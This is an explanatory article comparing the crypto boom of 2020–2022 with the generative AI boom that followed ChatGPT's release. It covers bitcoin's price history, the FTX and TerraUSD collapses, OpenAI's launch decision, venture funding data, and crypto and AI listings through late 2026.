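# How the crypto boom and the generative AI boom compare in hype, investor behaviour and profits

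## What were the two booms, and when did each happen?

The crypto boom was a rise in cryptocurrency prices and in funding for crypto companies. It ran from 2020 to November 2021 and collapsed during 2022. The AI boom is the surge of investment in generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. FTX, then one of the largest crypto businesses in the world, had filed for bankruptcy 19 days earlier. Within months, AI had replaced crypto as the fashionable investment.

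2023 was a slump year for crypto and the first full year of the AI boom, though some comparisons still refer to a "2023 crypto boom". Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, began the year at around $16,500, roughly a quarter of its 2021 peak. It rose to about $42,000 during the year, which may be why people use the phrase, but it stayed far below that peak. Customers of several failed crypto firms spent the year waiting for bankruptcy proceedings to return their money.

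### What there was to buy in crypto

A cryptocurrency is a unit of value that exists only as an entry in a shared record called a blockchain. AFP's *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026) describes a blockchain as a digital ledger that preserves the history of transactions and guarantees their integrity. Thousands of computers each hold a copy. New transactions go into the ledger in batches called blocks, and each block contains a short digital fingerprint calculated from the block before it. Altering an old entry would change that block's fingerprint and break the link to every later block, so the other computers would reject the altered copy.

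Miners add new blocks to bitcoin's ledger. Their computers guess numbers until one gives the new block a numerical fingerprint below a set threshold, and the winner collects newly issued bitcoin plus fees. The guessing is meant to use a lot of electricity, because that makes forging the ledger extremely expensive. Bitcoin miners moved to purpose-built chips years ago. Miners of ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly used GPUs until the Ethereum network ended mining in September 2022. GPUs are graphics chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. AI companies want the same kind of chip, since training or running a large AI model consists mostly of multiplications that a GPU can do in parallel.

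A token is any digital unit on a blockchain that its holder can sell or trade. Creating one takes little skill or money, and during the boom start-ups issued tokens to raise funds, much as a company might sell shares. But a share gives its owner a legal claim on the company, usually including a vote and a part of any profits it pays out. Most tokens carry no such claim, so their price depends heavily on what the next buyer will pay. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed price, usually one US dollar. Most issuers back that price with dollars or short-term government debt, but TerraUSD, whose failure shook the market in 2022, relied on a trading scheme involving a sister token.

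People bought all of these mainly on exchanges, businesses whose websites and apps let customers swap ordinary money for tokens and one token for another. Exchanges often held their customers' tokens too, so a single company, such as FTX, acted as marketplace, broker and custodian.

### Bitcoin's rise and collapse, 2020 to 2022

A bitcoin cost $250 in August 2015, about $7,000 at the start of 2020 and about $29,000 at the end of that year. The price passed $60,000 in the spring of 2021, lost half its value by July, and then rose again. *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, puts the November 2021 peak at $69,000. That was nearly ten times the price at the start of 2020.

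Crypto prices fell sharply in 2022. Cornelli and colleagues found that many coins, including bitcoin and ether, fell by around 75%. ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026) puts bitcoin's 2022 loss at more than 60%. The figures differ mostly because they start from different dates. Bitcoin had already dropped by about a third between its November 2021 peak and New Year, so a count that begins in January 2022 misses the first part of the fall. Measured from the peak, bitcoin lost about three quarters of its value.

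The crypto collapse wiped out over $1.8 trillion in value. More than $450 billion of that was lost in May and June 2022, after TerraUSD fell from one dollar to almost nothing within days. Another $200 billion was lost in November, when customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX and the exchange failed. Together these two episodes account for a little over a third of the total. The rest was lost in the surrounding months, with no single event to blame. Prices had been falling for a year and most of the value was already gone when FTX went bankrupt, though its bankruptcy is the moment most people remember and a convenient marker for the end of the boom.

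### ChatGPT and the AI boom

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next words in a huge amount of writing. Companies that train their own models of this size, such as OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, are called model developers. They need thousands of GPUs and large sums of money for training before they have anything to sell. Many more companies build products on models that others trained.

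Dowd (2023), in *It's been a tough year to raise VC*, reported that ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users within two months. The crypto exchange apps that Cornelli and colleagues tracked took six years to go from about 100,000 daily users to more than 30 million. The comparison is rough because one figure counts monthly users and the other counts daily users. People could try ChatGPT for free, whereas opening an exchange app generally meant putting money in, so a surge of crypto users was also a surge of investment. AI investors were mostly professionals at first.

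Many of them worked in venture capital, where specialist funds invest in young private companies in return for shares or, in crypto, often tokens. The funds expect most of these companies to fail and rely on one or two big winners to cover the losses. Jeff Laretto, a lawyer who advises technology companies, told Dowd that AI investors expected an even more extreme split, with nearly every company failing and a few becoming enormous.

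Dowd's employer, Carta, sees many funding rounds as they close because start-ups use its software to track who owns their shares. Among Carta's customers, AI companies raised $754 million in the first quarter of 2023 in Series A rounds, usually a start-up's first large fundraising after its initial seed money. That was 58% more than in the previous quarter. Series A funding for all other companies fell 54%, to just under $2.1 billion, and AI's share of the total rose from 10% to 27% in three months. In June 2023 the French model developer Mistral AI raised more than $100 million when it was four weeks old. Enthusiasm outpaced usage for a while, as ChatGPT's monthly user count fell for the first time that same month.

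The later course of the AI boom is harder to date than that of the crypto boom. Bitcoin trades around the clock at a public price, so anyone can look up the day it peaked. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in the boom's early years, and outsiders learned what they were worth only when the companies sold new shares to investors or staff sold old ones. By that measure, OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion in April 2023, $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion in October 2025. These figures need some caution because each applies the price of a small slice to the whole company, and nobody ever offered to buy all of OpenAI at that price. They still show the direction and speed of the change.

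Spending rose too. In early 2023 the news was about start-ups raising money to hire engineers and launch products. Since then most of the money has gone into data centres and the chips inside them, which count as capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets). Nvidia, which sells most of those chips, briefly became the world's most valuable listed company in June 2024.

Ordinary investors could buy shares in Nvidia and the big technology companies throughout the boom, but they had no simple way to own part of a leading model developer until Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price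 in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the shares opened 34% above the IPO price on 19 November. Anthropic raised more than a hundred times what all AI companies on Carta together had raised in Series A rounds in the first quarter of 2023. This comparison gives a sense of how much larger the sums had become, but it is a poor guide to total AI investment because Carta covers only its own customers and Series A is only one early stage.

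### Crypto's second rise, and the fall of 2026

Crypto later recovered. In January 2024 US regulators approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin, which let people invest in it through an ordinary brokerage account. Bitcoin passed its 2021 peak that March and reached $100,000 in December, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election on a promise of friendlier rules for crypto. Reuters' *Bitcoin hits new all-time record high* (2025) recorded a price of $125,835.92 on 6 October 2025 and credited institutional investors, Trump's policies and bitcoin's closer ties to the global financial system. The Defiant's *BTC Sets New ATH Above $126,000 as Analysts Expect ‘Tactically Bullish’ October* put that day's peak at $126,080 and the total value of all cryptocurrencies at about $4.4 trillion.

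The crypto and AI markets both rose for most of 2024 and 2025. Bitcoin reached its highest price, more than 80% above its 2021 peak, almost three years into the AI boom. The idea that AI simply replaced crypto therefore fits 2023 much better than later years.

IBTimes UK's *BTC Price Crashes to Lowest Level Since Late 2024* (2026) reported that bitcoin was trading at $58,100 to $59,000 on 25 June 2026, less than half its peak. It recovered a good part of the loss over the summer, but in early October it dropped below $83,000. dpa-AFX's *Cryptos Plunge; Bitcoin Drops Below $83k* (2026) described this as a "massive liquidation cascade", in which falling prices trigger forced sales of bets made with borrowed money, and those sales push prices lower still. Hackers also did damage that month with a $6.3 billion breach at Binance, a large exchange. Bitcoin trended downwards from then on.

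Bitcoin fell fastest in the first days of December. It dropped from about $54,000 on 3 December to $49,581 on the evening of 4 December GMT (AFP). By the next morning in New York it was at $41,399.77, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin down 13.8% at $41,399* (2026). That was about two thirds below the 2025 record, and somebody who had bought at the crypto boom's peak in November 2021 and held on for five years had lost 40% of their money. Cabral's *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (2026) noted that the price had not been so low since January 2024.

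AI contributed directly to this fall. Bitcoin owners approve payments with a private key, a secret number, and the network checks each approval against a matching public key. This is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A powerful enough quantum computer could do so, and investors have begun to worry that AI will find weaknesses sooner. In the first week of December, Anthropic announced a discovery relevant to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged faster upgrades. Reuters' *Bitcoin slides as AI threat to encryption worries investors* (2026) described investors selling the tokens they thought were exposed.

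The encryption scare, whether or not it was justified, seems to have been the main cause of the December plunge, because tokens that advertise protection against quantum computers rose while bitcoin fell. Zcash gained around 30% in a day and the much smaller Quantus nearly 40%. Fawad Razaqzada, a market analyst quoted by AFP, pointed out that crypto was already struggling. Investors expected the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which makes safer investments more attractive, and a slump in AI shares was driving people out of risky assets generally. Both probably contributed to the plunge, but neither explains why the quantum-resistant tokens rose. ABC News reported that the government's advisory had said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

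### The main dates side by side

| Date | Crypto | AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | | OpenAI opens its language model GPT-3 to outside developers |
| December 2020 | Bitcoin passes $20,000 for the first time | |
| November 2021 | Bitcoin peaks at about $69,000 | |
| May 2022 | TerraUSD collapses; over $450 billion of crypto value disappears by the end of June | |
| November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy on the 11th | OpenAI releases ChatGPT on the 30th |
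| January 2023 | Bitcoin starts the year at about a quarter of its peak | ChatGPT passes 100 million monthly users |
| April 2023 | | Share sale values OpenAI at nearly $30 billion |
| 2024 | US regulators approve bitcoin exchange-traded funds (January); bitcoin reaches $100,000 (December) | Nvidia briefly becomes the world's most valuable listed company (June) |
| October 2025 | Bitcoin sets its record of about $126,000 on the 6th | Share sale values OpenAI at $500 billion |
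| June 2026 | Bitcoin falls below $60,000 | |
| October 2026 | Hackers breach Binance; bitcoin drops below $83,000 after a summer recovery | |
| November 2026 | | Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in a record listing |
| December 2026 | Bitcoin falls to about $41,400 on the 5th | AI shares slump; AI advances raise fears about encryption |

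## Did the crypto collapse bring on the AI boom?

The crypto collapse probably did not bring on the AI boom, though it may have helped ChatGPT get attention. ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, but there is strong evidence that the collapse did not lead OpenAI to release it then. The collapse freed some investor attention for something new, but few people seem to have changed field. The timing was mostly a coincidence, in a year when rising US interest rates were pushing down both crypto prices and technology shares.

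### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT in November

OpenAI had most of the parts of ChatGPT long before FTX failed. The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) traces the chatbot itself to the same months. OpenAI's researchers wanted to improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and conversations with people would provide constant feedback. The first testers did not know what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build specialist chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kahn that releasing the general chatbot to the public was almost a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt.

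The order to release ChatGPT came in mid-November. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times article from early 2023 reprinted by Khaleej Times, describes the confusion among staff who had spent the year preparing a much better model, GPT-4, and now had two weeks to get an older one ready. Insiders said that executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first and thought public feedback would help them improve GPT-4. In June 2026 a Reuters report, also carried by Inside Retail, identified the rival as Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had heard rumours of its chatbot and told staff to produce one as quickly as they could.

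ChatGPT came out 13 days after the order, so the order came on about 17 November, six days after FTX's filing. Those dates mean FTX could have played a part. But the insiders who have described the decision cite rivals, feedback and the state of the product, and none of them mentions crypto. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), two researchers recalled that some colleagues wanted to wait for something more polished and that John Schulman, a co-founder, had the deciding vote. OODA Loop reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that executives spent an entire meeting on whether to release ChatGPT at all. Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI had noticed how much developers enjoyed talking to its models and built a demonstration around that. The accounts differ on who pushed hardest but are broadly consistent.

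Most of this is recollection, and people may remember their reasons selectively after a huge success, but one document dates from the time. On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted an extract. Altman wanted to release the model before Stability AI, a London start-up, or anyone else released one, and he thought doing so would make it harder for new competitors to raise money. He was writing about a different product, but the email shows he was already worried about rivals six weeks before FTX fell.

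OpenAI may also have had a financial motive for releasing ChatGPT. It was raising a large amount of money at the time, and Kahn noted that a cynic might link the two. OpenAI told him the timing was coincidental. A popular product would have helped the fundraising, but few people at the company expected ChatGPT to be one.

Without the rumours about Anthropic, ChatGPT would probably have come out a few months later. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT actually came out 19 days after FTX failed, and a gap of four months would have looked much less meaningful.

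The one link between crypto and the release date is Anthropic. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in the spring of 2022, so money from the crypto boom helped to pay for the rival that OpenAI was hurrying to beat. However, Reuters dated the first version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to early 2022, which suggests that the company could have alarmed OpenAI without FTX's help. In any case, this link came from the crypto boom and had nothing to do with the collapse.

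### How little OpenAI expected

OpenAI could hardly have planned ChatGPT to fill the gap left by crypto, because it expected few people to use it. About 50 friends and relatives of staff had tried the chatbot before its release, and only around 10% of them used it every day. The Verge reported that most guesses in an internal staff poll put the number of users between 10,000 and 50,000. The highest guess in a staff betting pool on the first week was 100,000, according to a report quoted in Willison (2023). ChatGPT passed one million users within five days. Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been "that enamored" of the chatbot (quoted in Willison, 2025), and Altman said in January 2023 that he had expected about a tenth of the hype.

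Staff had reasons for their doubts. OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. A chatbot from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had flopped that summer. In mid-November Meta took down another AI system, Galactica, after three days because it produced false research.

Even the size of ChatGPT's success is less certain than people usually assume. Dowd's figure of 100 million monthly users within two months was originally an outside estimate based on web traffic. Two people who knew OpenAI's internal numbers told the New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users at that point. Either number is hundreds of times what most staff had guessed, although their guesses may have been for a shorter period.

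### What was under way before FTX fell

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, before the crypto boom, when bitcoin cost around $10,000. It later added another $2 billion, which Kahn's magazine, Fortune, first revealed in January 2023. Documents that Kahn saw projected that OpenAI would spend $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff in 2022, against less than $30 million in revenue. OpenAI made those commitments before FTX's troubles became public.

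The public had also started to take an interest. In April 2022 OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from a written description, and by the end of September anyone could use it. In August Stability AI released a similar program, Stable Diffusion, as a free download. Programmers quickly built apps on top of it, and in October Stability AI raised about $100 million at a valuation of around $1 billion. Forbes reported that the excitement around tools like Stable Diffusion was one reason OpenAI revived its chatbot after shelving it that autumn.

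In the same month, October 2022, Meta told investors that AI would account for most of the growth in its capital expenditure the following year (Fast Company Middle East, *The crypto-to-AI pivot was a mirage*, 2023). The company had renamed itself in 2021 after the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that many crypto investors hoped would run on tokens. This change in its spending plans is good evidence that money was moving towards AI before FTX fell, though it does not show that Meta foresaw ChatGPT. Meta mainly wanted the computing power to choose which posts and adverts to show people.

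### Interest rates pushed both markets down

The US Federal Reserve sets a short-term interest rate that influences borrowing costs throughout the economy. It held this rate near zero from the start of the pandemic until March 2022, which helped both crypto and technology shares to rise. US inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, the highest in about 40 years. In response to rising inflation, the Fed raised its rate seven times between March and December, from a range of 0–0.25% to 4.25–4.5%. Four consecutive increases were 0.75 percentage points each, three times the usual size.

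Higher rates hurt technology companies more than most because much of these companies' profit is expected to arrive far in the future. If a safe investment pays an interest rate r, a payment of C dollars due in n years is worth C/(1 + r)ⁿ today. At a rate of 1%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $90.50. At 4% it is worth about $67.60, a quarter less. The same rise in rates takes only 3% off the value of $100 due next year. A young company whose profits are ten years away can therefore lose a large part of its value even if its business doesn't change.

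That formula doesn't apply directly to bitcoin, which pays its owner nothing. Interest rates affect bitcoin by changing what people could earn elsewhere. When savings earn almost nothing, people give up little by holding bitcoin, but by the end of 2022 US government debt paid more than 4%. Borrowing to buy crypto also became more expensive. Many traders had borrowed to buy, and they had to sell when prices fell.

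Crypto and technology shares fell together in 2022. Bitcoin and Meta's shares each lost 64% of their value, and Nvidia's shares lost half. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by a third, and the broader S&P 500 by 19%. Most of bitcoin's fall came before FTX failed.

Higher interest rates also contributed to FTX's failure by exposing a shortfall that fraud had created. After crypto prices fell in the spring of 2022, lenders asked for their money back from Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. His former colleagues testified at his trial that Alameda repaid the lenders with FTX customers' deposits. FTX then could not pay customers who wanted to withdraw their money in November.

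Interest rates mattered much more to share investors than crypto did, as one day that November shows. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the US government reported lower inflation than economists had expected. Investors concluded that the Fed would soon slow its rate rises, and the Nasdaq rose by more than 7%, its best day since 2020.

So interest rates explain why crypto and technology were both in a slump when ChatGPT appeared, but not why AI rose out of it. One reason is that OpenAI's main backer, Microsoft, did not need cheap loans. Microsoft had made $85 billion in pre-tax profit over the previous 12 months, and in January 2023 it agreed to put up to $10 billion more into OpenAI.

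### Did attention and people move from crypto to AI?

In February 2023 the bank JPMorgan reported that traders were turning from blockchain to AI, and soon afterwards Guy Oseary, a well-known backer of crypto companies, announced a $240 million fund for AI. But investors neglected other fields too. Aakrit Prasad, whose start-up sells AI tools for customer service, told Dowd that investors did not even want to meet founders unless their products used generative AI. That suggests ChatGPT drew investors away from every other kind of start-up. If the failure of crypto had been the main cause, start-ups in other fields should have benefited as well.

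Some crypto companies changed their pitch to emphasise AI. Irreverent Labs raised $40 million in May 2022, mostly from crypto funds, to build a game about fighting robot roosters, each of which would be an NFT, a token that records ownership of one particular digital item. A year later the company was presenting the game as a showcase for its AI technology, including software that predicts video. Fast Company Middle East argued that this was a change of emphasis, since the roosters were always meant to learn through AI. That may be fair to Irreverent Labs, but the article relied on three companies, each with an interest in showing that AI had been part of the plan from the start.

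The best direct figure for people changing field comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm. Garcia (2025), in *Crypto lost 1,000 jobs to AI since ChatGPT launched*, reported the firm's finding that crypto lost 1,000 jobs to AI over nearly three years, a loss offset by people who joined from other industries. The firm invests heavily in crypto and has a reason to present the sector as healthy, but the true loss would have to be many times larger to count as a mass migration.

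Counts of programmers show a bigger decline, but not where people went. Fortune (2024), citing the crypto investment firm Electric Capital, reported that the number of monthly active open-source crypto developers fell by a quarter, from about 29,600 at the end of 2022 to 22,266 a year later. Some of those who left surely went to AI. Others probably lost their jobs or stopped contributing because falling token prices had made the work less rewarding. Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, cut another 950 jobs in January 2023.

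A steeper fall began in early 2025. Weekly code changes to public crypto projects dropped from about 850,000 to 210,000, and the number of active developers fell to about 4,600, according to a CoinDesk report that Digital Today summarised. The 4,600 figure is not comparable with Electric Capital's count because the two use different data. The 2022 collapse can't be the main cause of this decline, which began more than two years after FTX failed, and for most of 2025 bitcoin was heading for a new record. Digital Today reported that many of those who left were going into AI. In *Why crypto developers are working less*, Hoang (2026) attributed the decline not only to the pull of AI but also to smaller token rewards for developers and to more projects keeping their code private, which removes work from the count even when nobody leaves.

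AI therefore seems to have drawn people out of crypto gradually, as it grew, and more strongly in 2025 and 2026 than right after FTX collapsed. Technology companies were also laying off many workers in late 2022. Meta alone announced 11,000 job cuts on 9 November, two days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, so AI companies could find experienced engineers without crypto failing.

### Crypto companies sell when prices are high

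Crypto companies' listings have closely followed crypto prices. Coinbase listed its shares on 14 April 2021, the day bitcoin reached a record of nearly $65,000. Bitcoin's price soon halved, and by the end of 2022 Coinbase's shares were almost 90% below their first-day closing price. Its rival Kraken said in April 2021 that it hoped to list in 2022. According to *Every Kraken IPO plan has failed* (Wise, 2026), Kraken still had no listing date in September 2022. It filed draft papers in November 2025, a month after bitcoin reached a new record, and froze the plan in March 2026 after prices had fallen. In September 2026 it postponed the listing until at least April 2027.

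Token sales depend even more on the mood of the market. A venture fund that buys shares in a start-up usually waits seven years or more to get its money back, but during the crypto boom funds could sell tokens soon after a project issued them, if they could find eager buyers. After FTX failed there were hardly any, and token offerings "dried up entirely", according to *Venture capitalists scarred by FTX collapse are sitting out the crypto scene* (Roberts, 2023). Start-ups delayed token launches partly because they feared a low price.

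ChatGPT could succeed in a slump, while token launches could not, mainly because it was free. OpenAI released it to learn how people used it, so it needed users but had nothing to sell them. A bad week in the markets made no difference to anyone who wanted help with an essay. The same would apply to any free product, whether or not it used AI.

AI companies do have to think about the market when they sell shares, and the 2026 listings make a better comparison with crypto. Several crypto firms had gone public in 2025 while prices were high. Gemini, an exchange, listed in September 2025, less than four weeks before bitcoin's record high. Its shares had lost nearly 90% by October 2026, according to *Recent crypto IPOs have been a wipeout for most investors* (Roberts, 2026), a review of about 20 such companies. BitGo, Bullish and eToro had lost between 55% and 65%. Roberts thought that excited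 markets had led banks and big investors to back almost any listing, though he also blamed weak businesses in a crowded field. Exceptions included the stablecoin issuer Circle, which was still trading close to its listing price.

Much as Kraken had, two smaller AI-related companies, SoftBank's energy business and the nuclear company Holtec, put off their listings in September 2026 after investors balked. Both had hoped to profit from demand for data centres (Goswami, 2026, *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*).

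Anthropic still went public, on a day when worries about AI sent the main US share indexes to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares fell about 9% the next day. Anthropic had filed confidentially with regulators in June, a week before OpenAI did. Reuters reported at the time that each company wanted to list first to influence how investors valued them both. As with ChatGPT, the race with a rival seems to have mattered more than the state of the market, though a less sought-after company would have struggled to sell shares that week. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic shares slide 9% after record IPO* noted that many other AI companies had pushed their listings back to 2027.

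## Did venture money move from crypto to AI?

Some venture money moved from crypto to AI, but far too little to explain the AI boom. Crypto start-ups raised at least $17 billion less in 2023 than in 2022, and most of that money seems to have left venture capital, when investors were cutting back almost everywhere. Even if all the funding that crypto lost between 2023 and 2025 had gone to AI, it would have paid for only about an eighth of the growth in US AI investment. The two big general firms that backed both industries, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, had put money into AI before crypto collapsed.

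### What start-ups in each field raised

Venture funding figures come from data companies that collect announcements and filings and decide which start-ups belong to which field, and these companies often disagree. For AI, the longest consistent series is in the AI Index, a yearly Stanford University report that adds up private investment in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. By its count, US investment was $23.6 billion in 2020 and $52.9 billion in 2021, fell to $47.4 billion in 2022, and has risen every year since. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the 2025 figure as $285.9 billion.

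Crypto start-ups raised $3.1 billion worldwide in 2020, $25.2 billion in 2021 and $26.8 billion in 2022, according to the data company CB Insights. From 2023 the most detailed figures come from Galaxy, a crypto finance company with an interest in the sector's health. Galaxy (2026) put the total at nearly $20 billion for 2025 and roughly $4 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Its 2025 total was more than twice its 2023 figure, according to an article on the website of Proof of Talk, a crypto conference in Paris, so the 2023 figure was below $10 billion.

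Combining two companies' counts is risky, but Galaxy's quarterly figures for 2022 suggest that these fit together reasonably well. The third quarter brought in $5.5 billion, the lowest of the year up to that point, according to Blockworks' *Funding Wrap*, so the first quarter brought in at least that much. Galaxy's *Crypto and Blockchain Venture Capital* described the $8 billion invested in late 2025 as the most since the second quarter of 2022, so that quarter must have brought in at least $8 billion. The three quarters therefore total at least $19 billion, which is compatible with CB Insights' $26.8 billion for the year.

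| Year | Crypto, worldwide (CB Insights to 2022, then Galaxy) | AI, US only (Stanford) | AI, worldwide (Crunchbase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.1bn | $23.6bn | |
| 2021 | $25.2bn | $52.9bn | |
| 2022 | $26.8bn | $47.4bn | |
| 2023 | under $10bn | $67.2bn | $65bn |
| 2024 | $11.5bn | $109.1bn | $114bn |
| 2025 | nearly $20bn | $285.9bn | $211bn |
| 2026 | $4bn (January–March) | | |

The worldwide AI figures are from Crunchbase, another data company, as reported by Çelebi (2026). In two of the three years they are lower than Stanford's figures for the US alone, probably because Stanford counts more kinds of company and investment. AI's estimated share of venture funding also depends heavily on what counts as an AI company. For 2025, Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) put it at just over a quarter, Crunchbase at half, and the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries,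 at 61%. The OECD's total of $258.7 billion includes $109.3 billion for AI firms that provide computing infrastructure and hosting, which a narrower count might leave out.

But everyone agrees on the direction. Bain's share was 7% in 2023, and the OECD's was 30% in 2022.

Estimates of crypto venture funding vary too. For the first quarter of 2026, the data company CryptoRank recorded $4.99 billion, about 25% more than Galaxy. Galaxy also includes an AI category in its crypto data, so a start-up working on both can appear in both industries' totals.

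### How much of the AI boom could crypto money explain?

In 2021 and 2022, US AI companies raised about $100 billion by Stanford's count, nearly twice what crypto companies raised worldwide. Because AI was already ahead, the fact that its funding in the second quarter of 2023 exceeded crypto's best quarter ever is weak evidence that investors moved from crypto to AI.

Crypto funding fell by at least $17 billion in 2023. Stanford's worldwide total for AI funding also fell, by about 7%, but the part that went to generative AI rose from roughly $3 billion to $25.2 billion. Much of the money for companies like OpenAI could therefore have come from investors who would otherwise have backed other kinds of AI.

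Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was larger than the total crypto start-ups raised in 2023, though Microsoft was to deliver the money over several years, partly as computing time. If Stanford counted all of it in 2023, other investors supplied about $12 billion of the $22 billion rise in generative AI funding.

Crypto funding fell by more than that $12 billion, so money leaving crypto could in theory have supplied all of it. But many other fields lost funding too. Crunchbase's worldwide total for all start-ups fell by $177 billion, from $462 billion in 2022 to $285 billion in 2023, and crypto accounted for about a tenth of that drop. If investors had drawn the $12 billion from every shrinking field in proportion to its losses, crypto would have contributed little more than $1 billion. The real figure could be anywhere between about $1 billion and $12 billion, though the way venture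 funds work makes the lower end more likely.

From 2023 to 2025, AI funding grew by far more than crypto funding fell. If crypto start-ups had kept raising money at their 2022 rate, they would have raised about $39 billion more over those three years: $17 billion in 2023, $15 billion in 2024 and $7 billion in 2025. US AI companies raised $462 billion in the same period, $320 billion more than they would have at their 2022 rate. Money leaving crypto could therefore account for about 12% of AI's increase. That is a generous estimate, because it compares crypto worldwide with AI in one country and assumes that every dollar crypto lost went to AI.

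By 2026 the two industries were hardly comparable in size. PitchBook (2026), a report from another data company, found that five companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter, nearly four times what all crypto start-ups raised in 2021 and 2022. US AI companies raised $355.9 billion in the first half, or 86% of all US venture money, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) put AI's share through September slightly lower, at 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in the US, or about $427 billion. That leaves roughly $71 billion for the third quarter, much less than the average for the first two quarters.

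Crypto funding recovered, doubling between 2023 and 2025, while AI funding more than tripled by Crunchbase's count, so investors were not simply choosing between them.

### Why a crypto fund can't just switch to AI

Venture firms mostly invest money from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. Limited partners promise a set amount to a particular fund, which usually lasts about ten years. The firm then asks for the money in instalments as it finds companies to back, mostly in the first three to five years. A legal agreement with the limited partners sets out what the fund may buy. A general technology fund can usually move from one field to another without asking them. A specialist crypto fund may be allowed to invest only a small share of its money in anything else, and its managers would need the limited partners' consent to turn it into an AI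 fund. They might well refuse, since many already own AI companies through other funds.

This also explains why crypto investment continued after prices collapsed. Andreessen Horowitz closed a $4.5 billion crypto fund in May 2022, the same month that TerraUSD failed. The firm had years to invest that money and had to put nearly all of it into crypto. Managers also have little reason to give money back, because they typically charge around 2% a year on the amount investors promised.

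Limited partners can move their money from crypto to AI more easily when a firm asks them to invest in its next fund, and here AI does seem to have hurt crypto. Eight new crypto venture funds raised about $1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That was the fewest new funds in any quarter since the third quarter of 2020, and the amount was about half the quarterly average for 2025. Galaxy blamed the turmoil of 2022 and 2023 first. It also said that AI had drawn some investor attention away from crypto, and that bitcoin exchange-traded funds and listed companies that stockpile crypto were competing for the same money. These let a pension fund get exposure to bitcoin without locking up its money for ten years.

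Specialist crypto funds raised only $8.75 billion in 2025, less than half of what crypto start-ups received. The rest must have come from money promised in earlier years and from companies and general venture firms. A few large deals accounted for much of the recovery. Established companies took 57% of the year's investment, the highest share Galaxy has recorded, so young start-ups benefited less than the total suggests.

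### Sequoia, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz

Sequoia Capital, an early backer of Apple and Google, invested $213.5 million in FTX. On 9 November 2022, two days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Sequoia told its limited partners that it now valued the stake at zero. The loss was embarrassing, but Sequoia could afford it, as $150 million of it fell on a fund whose other investments had gained about $7.5 billion.

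In early 2023 Sequoia cut its crypto fund from $585 million to $200 million, a year after launching it. The Wall Street Journal reported the change that July and said the smaller fund would concentrate on young start-ups, since the crash had left fewer large crypto companies to back. The cut released limited partners from $385 million of commitments, leaving them free to use the money elsewhere. If they had put all of it into AI, it would have made up 0.6% of the $65 billion in AI funding that Crunchbase counted for 2023.

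Sequoia was interested in AI before FTX failed. It reportedly bought OpenAI shares in 2021, and on 19 September 2022 two of its partners published an essay predicting that generative AI could create trillions of dollars of economic value. Three days later Sequoia published a long, admiring profile of Sam Bankman-Fried, which it took down when FTX collapsed.

Paradigm, a specialist crypto firm, had less freedom. It raised $2.5 billion in November 2021, the month bitcoin peaked, and later lost $278 million on FTX. In May 2023 the crypto news site The Block reported that Paradigm had removed references to crypto from the firm's description on its website and was widening its interests to include AI. Many people in crypto saw this as desertion, and some asked why a firm that had raised money for crypto was looking elsewhere. Matt Huang, a co-founder, replied on Twitter that Paradigm was still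 excited about crypto but that AI developments were too interesting to ignore. He also expected the two fields to overlap.

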